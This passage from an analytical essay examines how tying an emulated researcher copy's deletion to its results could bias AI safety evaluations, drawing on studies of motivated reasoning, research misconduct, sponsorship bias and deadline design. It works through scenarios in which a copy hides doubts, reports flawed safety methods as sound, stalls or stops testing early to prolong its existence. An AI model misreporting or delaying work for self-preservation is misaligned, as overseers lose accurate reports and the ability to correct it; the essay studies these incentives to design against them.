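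Doubts are the easiest findings to slant, because the copy only has to leave them out. Suppose it suspects that newer AI models could recognise the test and behave well during it, but has not shown this. Mentioning the suspicion would raise its chance of deletion by ten percentage points, so with V at 100, silence gains it 10. Guilt about staying silent subtracts perhaps only 5, because the suspicion may be wrong. With a 1% chance of detection and a loss of 100 if detected, the expected penalty is 1. The total loss of 6 is less than the gain of 10, so the copy keeps quiet. In the first example, the same copy reported a demonstrated flaw even though lying would have gained it six times as much.

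Once the copy is deleted, nobody can ask it whether anything about the study had worried it, as a colleague could ask a living scientist a year later. The doubt is lost, because neither the copy's notes nor the saved state contains it. If the operator had stored the copy instead, somebody could restart it and ask, though it might still have reasons not to answer openly.

### Slanting without meaning to

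In the model, the copy knows the truth and decides whether to tell it. But people also convince themselves of what they want to believe, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people who want a particular conclusion search their memories for beliefs and rules that support it, without noticing that a different wish would have led them to different beliefs. They also try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, so when they cannot, they often have to accept the unwelcome conclusion.

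In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and women showed it only when the article described the risk as serious. If heavy consumers had started out with a better opinion of caffeine, the men should have shown the same pattern. In a later experiment, readers with a reason to dislike a study's conclusion listed fewer strengths in its methods and rated the methods as less sound, though they could still tell the study's stronger parts from its weaker ones.

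Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested whether people judge evidence differently when they have a side to defend. They randomly assigned 98 business students to play the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a road accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages and guessed what a judge had awarded, with a reward for guessing accurately. In 26 pairs, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged $21,783 higher than the defendants'. In the other 23 pairs, the researchers first asked each student to list the weaknesses in their own case, and the gap was $4,676.

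Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. Warning people about it did not help. Babcock and colleagues say that students in earlier work who had learned of the bias expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune. Professional training may not help much either. Stark and Milyavsky cite research in which lawyers and law students were, on average, overconfident and self-serving once they represented a side.

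If a copy slants its findings in this way, c is close to zero, because it does not think it is doing anything wrong. If an examiner asks whether it is telling the truth, it will sincerely say yes. The Online Ethics Center warns that unintentional bias can be a more serious threat than deliberate misconduct, because biased researchers do not know that their behaviour has changed. Kunda's limits suggest that vague suspicions are most at risk. A copy could persuade itself that a suspicion was not worth mentioning much more easily than it could explain away a flaw that it could demonstrate whenever it liked. Hiding such a flaw would usually take deliberate deceit.

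Researchers disagree about how far wishes explain these results. Spamann (2024) prefers the term "role-induced bias", because earlier work found that the bias persists after people give up the role. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment in which people investigated a cheating case for either the university or the student. The experimenters told them to be fair and objective, but their assigned role still biased their judgement. If taking a side is enough to cause bias, a copy that sees itself as working for the company might favour the result the company hopes for even without a threat of deletion. Changing the ending rule would then remove only part of the bias.

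The bias's persistence does not settle the matter, because people may keep an opinion they formed while they had a reason to favour it. The caffeine experiment is also hard to explain by roles, since nobody assigned its readers a side. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) describe the further open question of whether material incentives can produce motivated reasoning by themselves or only when a conclusion also bears on a person's self-image. A brain emulation facing deletion might feel both pressures.

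### What a report of "sound" is worth

Suppose the company gives copies 200 safety methods to check, half of them sound and half flawed, and the copies judge correctly 90% of the time. Honest copies would call 90 of the sound methods and 10 of the flawed ones sound. A report of "sound" would therefore be right 90% of the time, and so would a report of "flawed".

Now suppose the copies report half of the flaws they find as "sound". They believe that 100 methods are flawed, and 90 of those really are. The misreporting moves 45 flawed methods into the "sound" group, along with 5 sound methods that the copies wrongly thought were flawed. That group now holds 150 methods, of which 95 are sound, so a report of "sound" is right only about 63% of the time. Of the 50 methods that the copies still call flawed, 45 really are. A report of "flawed" is therefore still right 90% of the time, because a copy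 that expects deletion for bad news has no reason to invent a flaw.

| Share of the flaws it finds that the copy hides | Chance that a method it calls sound is sound | Flawed methods it calls sound, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10 |
| 10% | 83% | 19 |
| 20% | 77% | 28 |
| 50% | 63% | 55 |
| All | 50% | 100 |

If the copy hides only one flaw in ten, nearly twice as many flawed methods pass. If it hides every flaw, readers learn no more from its report than from a coin toss.

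Honest copies also lose credibility. If the company believes that half of all flaws go unreported and cannot tell which copies are honest, it has to treat every report of "sound" as 63% reliable. The National Academies make a similar point about medicine, where people may not accept even valid research if the researchers had prominent secondary interests.

Asking a second copy helps less if both copies tend to misreport on the same occasions. Two copies started from one saved state and facing the same ending rule will tend to do this, because they will have much the same V and c. Suppose that in half of all cases both copies would hide any flaw they found, and in the other half neither would. One report of "sound" then makes the method 63% likely to be sound, and two such reports make it 64% likely. If both copies were honest and made their mistakes independently, two reports of "sound" would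 make it almost 99% likely.

### A copy devoted to the cause

A company would presumably choose to emulate someone who cares about alignment, and such a copy might consider a false report extremely bad. If c were 500 instead of 40, the copy would not call a flawed method sound in any of the examples above. This is a strong objection to the idea that the copy would lie outright.

Conscience is weaker against omissions, because the copy has to recognise a doubt as important before it can feel wrong about hiding it. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that people can strongly want to be accurate and also strongly want a particular answer. Kunda cites several experiments in which incentives or instructions to be accurate failed to remove people's biases.

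Devotion can also raise V, because a copy may want more time for the sake of the project. Suppose devotion multiplies both V and c by ten, while the expected penalty stays at 30. The copy in the first example reported the flaw because it would have gained 60 by lying and lost 70. Now it would gain 600 and lose 430, so it lies. Those numbers are probably too pessimistic, since a devoted copy should care far more about a hidden flaw in a safety method than about two months of its own work. But if its doubt is small, it might well believe that staying on would do more good than speaking up.

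A Scottish judge was similarly suspicious of devoted researchers in 2005, when he ruled against a lifelong smoker who had sued Imperial Tobacco. As Bero and Grundy recount, he considered the company's well-paid experts less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, who had dedicated their careers to their research. Bero and Grundy think that concern about such commitments diverts attention from money, for which there is much better evidence of systematic bias, and that personal commitments can pull researchers in either direction. A devoted copy whose ending depended on its results could be under both influences. The rule could favour one answer, and the copy's devotion could give it a respectable reason to reach that answer.

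### When bad news keeps a copy running

So far we have assumed that the company wants to hear "sound". A team whose job is to find faults might instead extend the run of a copy that reports something alarming and delete one that finds nothing. Then qS is greater than qF, and a copy that has found the method sound can gain by inventing or exaggerating a flaw. The earlier arithmetic applies with the labels swapped. If the copy reports half of the methods it believes sound as "flawed", a report of "flawed" is right only about 63% of the time, while a report of "sound" is still right 90% of the time.

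False alarms may do less harm than false reassurance, because the company wastes time on a good method instead of relying on a bad one. But a company that has chased several invented flaws may ignore a real one. False alarms may also be harder to expose, because a copy can always say that a suspected flaw needs more investigation, whereas anyone can refute a false report that a method is sound by demonstrating the flaw.

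The two pressures would cancel only if the copy believed they were equal, so that its findings made no difference to its ending. More often, a copy might expect its run to last longest if it reports a problem serious enough to need further work but not so serious that the company gives up on the method. It would then have reason to play down a fatal flaw and exaggerate a trivial one.

A reader can correct for a bias only if they know its direction. Suppose half of the methods under review are sound. Half of the copies reviewing them believe that bad news will end their run, the other half believe that it will prolong it, and each copy misreports half of the findings that it believes would shorten its run. A reader who cannot tell which kind of copy wrote a report should put a 75% chance on its verdict being correct, whether that verdict is "sound" or "flawed".

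## Why a copy might prolong a task that ends with its deletion

A copy that expects to be deleted whichever verdict it gives has no reason to prefer "sound" to "flawed", but it does have a reason to delay its verdict. Suppose the company will delete the copy in the 30-day assignment when the copy submits its report, or at the end of day 30 if it has submitted nothing. If the copy reaches the correct verdict on day 10, it can exist for another 20 days by waiting until day 30 to submit it.

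A copy that doesn't finish its task is sure to continue until day 30, whereas misreporting only improves its chances of continuing. Delaying may also trouble its conscience less, since it never has to call a flawed method sound.

At Hanson's thousandfold speed, a 20-day delay for the copy would hold the company up for about 29 minutes. At human speed, it would hold the company up for nearly three weeks, which could matter a great deal if the company were waiting to release a model. The delay can also distort the evidence at either speed. To justify carrying on, the copy has to express doubts it no longer has, so anyone who reads its notes on day 15 will think the question is more open than it is.

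### How delay passes for care

Researchers can prolong a project in many ways that seem reasonable. A copy that has tried the safety method on 40 AI models could repeat the tests with different settings. It could widen the question to include the larger models the company plans to build next. Or it could report every few days that the work is nearly complete except for one more complication.

Schulte and Verbeck (2021), in *Strategic Delay in R&D Projects*, explain why employers struggle to detect this. A researcher usually can't pass off an unfinished project as finished, but can easily pretend that a finished one is still under way. An employer who lacks the researcher's expertise has to take the researcher's word for it. In their model, a researcher has two periods in which to succeed and may earn more by reporting an early success late. The employer can pay extra for early reports, but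 that distorts how hard the researcher works in each period. Or the employer can start the project late, which leaves no early success to hide but gives up half the available time.

Suppose the company gives 100 copies one assignment each. Half of the assignments can be finished within 10 days, and the other half take longer. If half of the copies that finish by day 10 hide it, 75 assignments will appear unfinished that day, but only 25 of those copies will be stalling. Deleting all 75 would stop two honest copies for every one that was stalling. The company could time a second copy on the same task, but if that copy would also be deleted when it finished, it would have the same reason to stall.

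The copy may not realise that it is stalling. *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation*, an essay on the Read the Sequences website, describes "motivated continuation", in which someone with a hidden reason to avoid a conclusion keeps asking for more evidence. Its example is the statistician R. A. Fisher, who insisted that nobody had shown smoking to cause lung cancer. Fisher smoked, and tobacco firms paid him as a consultant, so the essay suggests that he may have had a hidden motive to find the existing evidence insufficient. It advises suspicion when the evidence favours an unwelcome conclusion and the researcher calls for more that is expensive and slow to gather. Sometimes, though, a careful researcher does need such evidence.

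### Paying for experiments that may fail

Economists have studied similar problems in research that one person funds and another carries out. *The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2001) considers an entrepreneur with an idea that may or may not work. An investor pays for one round of research at a time, and in each round the entrepreneur can do the research or pocket the money. If the idea is good, each round of research has some chance of success, so every failure makes the idea look less promising. Success earns the entrepreneur a share of the proceeds but ends the funding. If she pockets the money, she learns nothing about the idea and can ask for another round.

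Suppose a round costs 2, success pays 100, and a good idea has a 20% chance of succeeding in each round. If there is a 15% chance that the idea is good, another round is worth 0.15 × 0.2 × 100 = 3, more than it costs. But the entrepreneur could pocket the 2 instead, so she will do the research only if she expects to get at least 2 from it. The investor also needs to get 2 back, so the round would have to be worth at least 4. Funding therefore stops once the chance that the idea is good falls below 20%, although research is worth its cost until that chance falls below 10%. If the chance starts at 50%, the investor gives up after at most seven failed rounds instead of ten.

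The entrepreneur needs an even larger share if success would also make her lose future rounds of funding. Bergemann and Hege find that an investor who can see how she uses the money has to release it more and more slowly, to make prolonging the project less attractive. But projects are worth more when the investor can't see how she uses the money. Such an investor becomes more pessimistic after every round without a success, whether or not she did any research, so the funding is bound to end. Similarly, a company that grew more sceptical each day might discourage stalling better than one that followed the work closely and let the copy persuade it to keep waiting.

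In *Incentives for experimenting agents*, Hörner and Samuelson (2013) study a funder who makes the offers but cannot commit to future ones (a condition specified in an earlier version of the paper). The more the researcher stands to gain from further funding after a failure, the more the funder must pay for effort now. The funder therefore has a reason to make the future less attractive. In the most efficient arrangements, the researcher experiments as much as possible for an initial period, and then the relationship switches to the worst terms the two could sustain. For a copy, this implies that a generous policy on extensions would increase the reward needed to persuade it to finish today.

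In these models the researcher wants money. *Don't Kill the Goose that Lays the Golden Eggs* (Katolnik and Schöndube) comes closer to the copy's situation by studying a manager who benefits simply from being on the project. Effort makes success more likely but shortens the time the manager can expect to enjoy the job. A strict deadline reduces the incentive to delay, but it also makes the project less likely to finish on time. *Designing Deadlines* (Madsen, 2022) considers an expert who advises a firm on a project of uncertain scope and wants to stay employed. The best contract combines a deadline with payments that shrink as it approaches, so the expert loses money by waiting.

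### Deadlines and self-reported progress

Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, ask whether a funder can make any use of progress reports that nobody can check. They cite a 2006 survey in which 86% of software practitioners said they had encountered false reports, most often in estimates and status updates. The survey figure counts people who had ever encountered a false report, so it doesn't show how common false reports are.

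The analysis begins with a project that needs a single breakthrough. The researcher can work on it or secretly divert the funds, and the funder sees the breakthrough when it comes. If the researcher were sure to be honest, the funder would pay until the project succeeded. A deadline is useful only because it limits how much the researcher can divert. Suppose success is worth 1,000 and takes ten days of work on average, and each day costs 40. If diverting a day's funds is worth 10 to the researcher, the best deadline is about 18 days, and the project succeeds 83% of the time. If diverting them is worth 40, the best deadline is about 4 days, and the success rate falls to 33%.

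The main model adds an earlier breakthrough that only the researcher can see. In the safety assignment, the copy might first have to work out how a model could evade the test and then demonstrate it. With one fixed deadline, a researcher who still needs both breakthroughs near the end gives up and diverts the remaining funds, because halving the time left roughly quarters the chance of making both but only halves the gain from diversion. The funder could demand a progress report before the deadline and end the project if the researcher reported no breakthrough, but then a researcher without one would claim to have made it and divert the funds until the deadline.

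Green and Taylor's solution is a soft deadline. The funder guarantees support until a certain date and then asks about progress. If the researcher reports the first breakthrough, the funder allows a short, fixed time for the second. If not, the project goes on probation, and the funder may end it at a random time until the researcher reports progress. Once the researcher does, the funder allows the same short, fixed time for the second breakthrough.

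Suppose that short time is six days. The funder sets the risk of termination at about 15% a day, so that probation would also last six days on average if the researcher never reported progress. A researcher without a breakthrough gains nothing by lying, because a lie would secure six days to divert funds, the same number the researcher can expect on average by telling the truth. A researcher who has made the first breakthrough needs only one more and prefers a guaranteed six days to the risk of a sudden ending. Both therefore have reason to answer truthfully, and the payment for success is large enough to keep them working.

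### What changes when the researcher is a copy

Green and Taylor's scheme depends on that payment. In their one-breakthrough model, the reward for finishing early must at least match what the researcher could have gained by diverting funds for the remaining time, plus something extra because a day's work brings only a chance of success. A copy that settled the question on day 10 has already done the work, so the company would only have to make up for the 20 days it would lose by reporting. But money is of little use to a copy facing deletion, unless it can buy more running time or help someone the copy cares about. The obvious compensation is 20 more days after it reports, which turns the assignment into a fixed-length run.

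The models also assume that a day of diversion is worth no more to the researcher than it costs the funder, which makes it cheaper to pay researchers than to let them waste the funds. But a copy that values its life could easily value a day of it above the price of the computer time. Letting the copy run may then be the cheapest way to reward it, and a contract designed to keep its run as short as possible could cost the funder more overall.

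The soft deadline also depends on the researcher valuing six guaranteed days the same as an uncertain run that averages six. A copy that dreaded a sudden ending would prefer the guaranteed days and might falsely claim progress to get them. A copy that hoped to last longer than average might hide a real breakthrough to stay on probation. Without a reward for success, neither would have a selfish reason to finish the task.

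The funder in these models can also confirm that a product works, but nobody can confirm a verdict of "sound" in the same way. A copy could therefore hand in a verdict before doing the work, as well as hide one it had already reached. Green and Taylor also assume that the funder will keep any promise written into the contract, but a copy has no obvious way to enforce one after its deletion.

Green and Taylor's researcher cares about the project's success only because of the payment. A copy of a dedicated alignment researcher might also care about the people who need the answer, which would help the company. If the copy knew on day 10 that it had finished, this concern could outweigh everything else and lead it to hand in its report, even if it very much wanted the other 20 days. The concern is a weaker protection against motivated continuation, because the copy would then believe that the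 project needed another week of checks.

### Stopping at a comfortable answer

The Read the Sequences essay also describes the opposite error, "motivated stopping", in which someone reaches a welcome conclusion and stops looking for evidence against it. The warning sign is plenty of unexamined evidence that would be quick and easy to check.

The rule that ends a run for disappointing results gives the copy a reason to stop testing early. Suppose that on day 6 the copy has found nothing wrong with the method but thinks there is a 20% chance that it has a serious flaw. Four more days of testing would find such a flaw half the time, so the extra testing has a 10% chance of finding one. If reporting a flaw raises the chance of deletion by 60 percentage points, an honest copy lowers its chance of continuing by 6 points by doing the extra tests. It can avoid that risk by reporting "no flaw found"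 on day 6.

A company that tries to prevent delay can also cause copies to stop too early. If it gives several copies the same question and keeps only the first to answer, each copy will want to report before it has checked its work properly. Madsen's shrinking payments could have a similar effect where the employer can't tell finished research from hasty work. Deleting a copy when it finishes usually prolongs the task instead, because every unexamined piece of evidence gives the copy a reason to keep running.

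### Promising results that never become final

A company could easily combine these pressures by ending a run when the work is complete or when it disappoints at an interim review. Suppose the company reviews a copy's work on days 10, 15, 20 and 25, and deletes any copy still running at the end of day 30. At each review, it continues 90% of the runs whose unfinished work looks promising and 20% of those that look disappointing. A copy that always reports promising progress can expect about 15 more days after day 10. One that always reports disappointing progress can expect just over one more day, and one that submits a final verdict on day 10 gets none.

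A copy that has demonstrated a fatal flaw in the method by day 10 therefore has reason to hide both the flaw and the fact that it has finished. It might write that the method has performed well so far and that two checks remain. On day 30 it has nothing left to gain by hiding the flaw, so even a mild conscience might lead it to tell the company about the flaw then, 20 days late.

That honesty on the last day depends on the copy believing that day 30 is the end. Feng, Westerfield and colleagues model a contractor whose project may suffer setbacks. After a late setback, the sponsor's best policy is to choose at random between cancelling the project and extending it. A sponsor who can't commit to that random choice grants more time instead. A copy that expected this could report a setback on day 28, get another ten days, and face the same choice near the end of the extension.

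*The Importance of Being Honest* suggests a way to counter both pressures. It finds that when a researcher could fake a success, the funder may do best to reward later successes, even if only the first one matters. This works because only a researcher whose first success was genuine has good reason to expect more. The company could likewise promise the copy follow-up work if independent tests confirmed its verdict. A correct report would then extend the run instead of ending it, but the copy would have the same reason to delay the last piece of follow-up work.

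## How job insecurity affects the work of human scientists

Many living scientists know they could lose their funding or their post after a disappointing year. Unlike a deleted copy, they can look for another job, but their behaviour is still the best available evidence of how human researchers work when their future depends on their results.

The studies behind the common claim that insecurity makes scientists dishonest measure several different things. Some count fabricated data and other misconduct. Others examine whether published results are suspiciously favourable, which can happen without anyone breaking a rule, or whether insecure people avoid risky projects. The evidence that insecurity causes misconduct is weak and mixed. There is good evidence that research tends to favour whoever pays for it, though fear of losing the money may not be the reason. The strongest evidence, which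 includes a randomised experiment, is that the threat of early termination makes people cautious.

### What scientists admit to

Scientists often blame insecurity for misconduct. In *Assessing research misconduct in Iran*, 80.2% of the medical faculty surveyed rated pressure for tenure as a strong influence on misconduct, and 71.1% said the same of the need to publish. But the survey measured opinions about why people cheat, and respondents may have been repeating a familiar explanation.

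For *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna et al., 2022), 6,813 academics in the Netherlands completed a survey about their own conduct over the previous three years. The questions on misconduct used randomised response, in which chance partly determines each answer, so a "yes" doesn't prove that the person committed misconduct. In a simple version, each person secretly rolls a die, says "yes" if it lands on six, and otherwise answers honestly. If 20% of people say "yes", about 16.7 percentage points come from people who rolled a six. The other 3.3 come from the five-sixths who answered honestly, so about 4% of people have done what the question asked about.

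The Dutch estimates were 4.3% for fabricating data and 4.2% for falsifying them. Far more respondents, 51.3%, said they frequently engaged in at least one of 11 questionable practices that fall short of fraud. People who felt more pressure to publish were more likely to do so, with an odds ratio of 1.22, which would raise a 50% chance to 55%.

For fabrication and falsification, Gopalakrishna and colleagues emphasise other influences. People who thought reviewers were likely to detect misconduct had 38% lower odds of committing it. This fits the earlier model of a copy's choice, in which a higher chance of detection makes lying less attractive. But the researchers surveyed people only once, so they cannot tell what caused what. Someone who has cut corners might afterwards blame the pressure, or decide that reviewers are unlikely to notice.

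Pressure to publish is also a poor measure of insecurity. *Perceptions of Scientific Authorship Revisited* cites survey work from Germany, Austria and Switzerland in which researchers of high academic status reported relatively high pressure, though they usually have the safest jobs. In the Dutch survey, PhD candidates and junior researchers were more likely to use questionable practices frequently. This could be because they have temporary contracts or because they have less experience with good research practice.

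These surveys also don't measure how much of the literature is unreliable. Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024), in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, surveyed 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in four other countries. They found that many researchers had used questionable practices, but not systematically, and they warn that people often confuse how many researchers have used a practice with how often they use it.

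### Retracted papers and duplicated images

Another approach is to start with papers that turned out to be wrong and look at who wrote them. *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage* (Fanelli, Costas and Larivière, 2015) compared 611 papers that had been retracted, usually for misconduct, with 1,181 papers published in the same journals at about the same time. It also compared 2,226 papers whose authors had corrected a mistake with 4,285 papers matched in the same way.

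Fanelli and colleagues found that the most productive authors had fewer retractions, as did frequently cited authors. If pressure to publish drove misconduct, the most productive authors might be expected to have more. Retractions were also no more common in countries that tie individual careers to publication performance, such as the United States, Germany and Spain. In countries that pay scientists cash for publications, retractions were generally more common when the researchers examined each paper's last author, but not when they examined the first.

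One result does fit the idea that insecurity matters. Early-career scientists, who often lack permanent posts, were more likely to have a paper retracted. But they also have less training and less of a reputation to lose, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

The productivity result is less reassuring than it looks. Scientists who publish a lot have usually met the demands of their jobs and may have the least reason to fear losing them, whereas a colleague close to losing a post may have published very little. Retractions also reflect only the misconduct that somebody has discovered, and journals may be slower to retract a famous author's papers.

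Highly cited authors were more likely to correct their papers, which is voluntary and carries no penalty. Their security may make them more willing to admit doubts and mistakes, since one mistake cannot ruin them. But their papers also have more readers to find the errors.

Duplicated images can reveal possible misconduct before a journal acts. Biologists often publish photographs of Western blots, which show whether a sample contains a particular protein, and a dishonest author can reuse or alter a photograph to represent an experiment that never took place. *Testing Hypotheses on Risk Factors for Scientific Misconduct via Matched-Control Analysis* compared papers with and without suspicious duplications. The duplications were more common in countries that pay cash for publications and less common in countries that reward them with career advancement, such as through a tenure track. This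 seems to count against job insecurity as a cause, because a scientist on a tenure track can lose the job at the end of it, although these countries also differ in their laws, their academic culture and how they punish misconduct.

Fanelli, Schleicher and colleagues (2022), in *Do individual and institutional predictors of misconduct vary by country?*, compared scientists within the same country by matching 293 papers containing duplications with 586 that had none. In countries that pay cash rewards for publishing, which in this sample were China and South Korea, the risk of duplication was higher for first authors who were early in their careers, published more, had more citations and worked at lower-ranked universities. In the other countries, especially the United States, Britain and Canada, these patterns were absent or reversed.

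The payments could be large. China's lowest-tier universities paid an average of $1,661 for an article in *PLoS ONE*, the journal that published all the papers in the sample. That was more than four times what top-tier universities paid. Some Chinese institutions offered up to $165,000 for a paper in *Nature* or *Science*. These rewards resemble an ending conditional on results, because a great deal depends on a single piece of work. But an extra payment is different from the loss of a livelihood. Also, about a quarter of the duplications were of a kind most likely caused by honest mistakes.

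These studies give little support to the claim that insecurity generally makes scientists fabricate results. They do not rule out that it tempts some scientists, since nobody has randomly assigned scientists to secure or insecure jobs and compared their rates of fraud. A copy whose life depended on one report would also be in a more extreme position than almost anyone in these samples.

### More positive results where scientists publish more

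A scientist under pressure may publish only the experiments that worked, without ever considering fraud. In *Do Pressures to Publish Increase Scientists' Bias?*, Fanelli (2010) looked for this bias in 1,316 papers that scientists in the United States published between 2000 and 2007. Fanelli recorded whether each paper reported support for the hypothesis it tested, without looking at where the scientists worked, and then compared the share of positive results in each state with the number of papers the state's academics published per head.

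Papers from the more productive states were more likely to report positive results. After allowing for research spending and type of study, each additional paper per academic was associated with 13.3 times the odds of a positive result. The ratio is so large because one paper per academic is a large difference. If 80% of papers in one state report positive results, and academics in another state publish an average of 0.2 more papers each, Fanelli's estimate implies a figure of about 87% for the second state (95% confidence interval 82% to 91%). By an approximate measure, the full model explained only about 5% of the variation between papers.

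Productive states may also report more positive results because they have better universities, whose scientists choose better hypotheses and test them more competently. Fanelli accepts that he cannot rule this out but doubts that it explains everything. If good facilities were responsible, states that spent more on research should also have had a higher share of positive results, but they tended to have a lower one. He adds that in some states, including Michigan and Ohio, between 95% and 100% of the sampled papers reported positive results. It is hard to believe that honest and complete reporting would produce such high rates, since even good scientists are often wrong.

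Even if Fanelli is right about bias, his data are for whole states rather than individual scientists, so the biased papers could have come from professors with secure jobs. The data also don't show what happened to the negative results. Scientists may have left them unpublished or changed the analysis until they got a positive result.

Bias towards positive results is also older than the present competition for academic jobs. *Publication bias in the social sciences since 1959* describes an early study by Sterling of roughly 300 psychology articles, more than 97% of which reported statistically significant results. Sterling found much the same when he repeated the study some thirty years later. Growing pressure may have worsened the bias in some fields, but journals were already publishing mostly positive results in the 1950s, and scientists with permanent jobs also have reason to want their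 papers accepted.

### Results that please the sponsor

The scientists in these studies benefit from finding any result, but a copy that will be deleted for disappointing its company needs a particular one, as a scientist testing a sponsor's product might. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed the evidence on such sponsorship for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical research. Their review, *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, pooled papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding.

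Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often, which suggests that part of the bias arises in the writing.

The pattern is well established, but it has several possible causes. A researcher may fear losing the next contract. The company may also choose the comparison its product is most likely to win, pay mainly for trials of promising products, or leave bad results unpublished. The review compared studies by funder and did not measure whether the researchers were afraid. A company running copies could use some of the same methods, such as giving them only questions whose answers it expected to like. These methods would bias the published evidence even if no copy cared about being deleted.

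Fanelli and colleagues suggest that commercial interest could instead discourage misconduct, because a company that misreports its results may later lose money selling a product that does not work. They found no statistically significant association between industry funding and duplicated images. Their study covered a different kind of research from the Cochrane review, and relatively few of the authors in its sample worked in industry, so it could have missed an association. The two results are also compatible, because researchers can favour a sponsor without faking images, by choosing a convenient comparison or writing a generous conclusion.

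### A lemonade stand that might close early

None of these studies could threaten randomly chosen scientists with an early end to their work, but Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, did something similar with volunteers in a laboratory. Each participant ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing from more than six million combinations of location, price, lemonade colour, lemon content and sugar content. After each round, participants saw their profit and a hint about one of their choices, for example that customers found the lemonade too sweet.

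They began with a letter from the stand's previous manager, who recommended selling expensive, sour, green lemonade in the business district. The manager admitted never having tried another location. The advice was decent, but the best strategy was to sell cheap, sweet, pink lemonade near the school. Someone who moved to the school and kept most of the old recipe would do badly at first, so finding the best strategy usually meant accepting some poor rounds.

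Ederer and Manso randomly assigned the participants to five groups, which differed only in how they were paid. One group earned a fixed wage, and another earned half of its profits from all 20 rounds. A third group earned nothing for the first ten rounds and half of its profits from the last ten, so early failures didn't reduce its pay. The last two groups were paid like the third, except that a participant's game ended after ten rounds if their profits were below 800 francs, the experiment's currency. In one of these groups, people whose game ended early received 250 francs in severance pay, which is half of the 500 francs that somebody making a profit of 100 francs a round would have earned in the last ten rounds.

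| Payment | People | Choices of a new location in rounds 1–10 | At the school in the final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from rounds 11–20 | 47 | 82% | Over 80% |
| Same, with a threat of early ending | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| Same, with the threat and severance pay | 78 | 59% | 65% |

The threat cut the share of early choices in a new location from 82% to 47%. A difference that large would almost never arise by chance, and because participants were assigned to groups at random, the threat must have caused it. Participants later said the threat had forced them to concentrate on the business district. Under the threat, more risk-averse people explored less than others and were less likely to end up at the school. Ederer and Manso advise caution about that comparison because they could not assign attitudes to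 risk at random.

The benefit of severance pay is less certain. The final-round figures for the two threatened groups leave out people whose game had ended early (13 of the 71 without severance pay and 21 of the 78 with it). This makes both groups' success rates look higher, because those who explored and failed are missing. If we count them as not having found the school, the success rates fall to roughly 37% and 47%. When Ederer and Manso compared where everyone was selling at the end of the first ten rounds, the advantage of severance pay was no longer statistically significant. The rise in early exploration from 47% to 59% was only barely significant. Other measures, such as how widely participants varied their recipes, showed no clear benefit.

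### Why early failure discourages exploration

In a second experiment by Ederer and Manso, thirty people played a two-round gold-prospecting game. A visit to a familiar mountain cost the player 0.25 nuggets and yielded 100 nuggets half of the time. A visit to an unfamiliar mountain cost 0.75 nuggets, and in one version that mountain had a 35% chance of being rich. A rich mountain yielded 100 nuggets every time and a poor one yielded nothing, so a single visit showed the player which kind it was.

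If players keep 10% of what they find in both rounds, visiting the familiar mountain twice earns them 9.5 nuggets on average after costs. Trying the unfamiliar mountain first, and switching to the familiar one if the first is poor, earns about 9.1. If players are paid only for the second round, trying the unfamiliar mountain first earns about 5.6 after costs, while the best alternative, staying at home and then visiting the familiar mountain, earns about 4.8. Exploring is now better because a player who has a bad first round loses only the cost of the visit. In the experiment, 9 of the 30 people tried the unfamiliar mountain when they were paid for both rounds, and 24 tried it when they were paid only for the second.

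Tolerating failure is not always worthwhile. Ederer and Manso calculated that when the unfamiliar mountain had only a 5% chance of being rich, the employer would have made more money by paying for both rounds. Likewise, if other teams had already examined a safety method thoroughly, searching it for a new kind of flaw might waste computer time.

The experiments measured exploration but could not measure honesty, because the computer recorded every profit, so nobody could misreport one. The stakes were also low: the lemonade participants earned about $24 on average for roughly an hour. Ederer and Manso set the 800-franc threshold so that people could reach it without exploring. If the previous manager's strategy had been too poor to reach it, the threat might have encouraged people to try other strategies.

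Suppose the company reviews the copy's progress on day 10 of the 30-day assignment and deletes it if it has little to show. The copy could spend those ten days inventing a new way for a model to hide its abilities, but it would have nothing to report if the idea failed. Or it could run the standard test on more models and be sure of having results. A copy that dreads deletion has a reason to run the standard test. Its report would be accurate, but the copy would be less likely to discover a serious flaw that nobody had thought of.

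Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and two other institutions began repeating the lemonade experiment in March 2025. Their registry entry, *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, gives April 2026 as the end date and lists the trial as ongoing.

### Long grants and tenure

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, found a similar pattern among leading biologists. They compared 73 investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, with nearly 400 accomplished scientists who relied on grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The institute funds people for five years at a time, is lenient at the first review, and gives those it does not renew two more years of support while they look for other funding. The government grants had shorter review cycles, required scientists to specify in advance what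 they would deliver, and were hard to renew after a failure.

Azoulay and colleagues estimate that the institute's support led its scientists to publish 39% more papers overall, and 96% more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1%. Its scientists also moved into new subjects more often and had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that received fewer citations than even their least-cited earlier work. One would expect more successes and more failures if security encouraged people to take risks.

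Scientific research is closer to an emulated researcher's work than running a lemonade stand is, but the institute did not choose its scientists at random. Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for differences they could measure, such as past publications, by giving more weight to government-funded scientists who resembled the institute's own. The institute may still have been good at spotting promise that publication records don't show. It also gave its scientists more money, which may explain some of the difference that would otherwise be credited to its patience.

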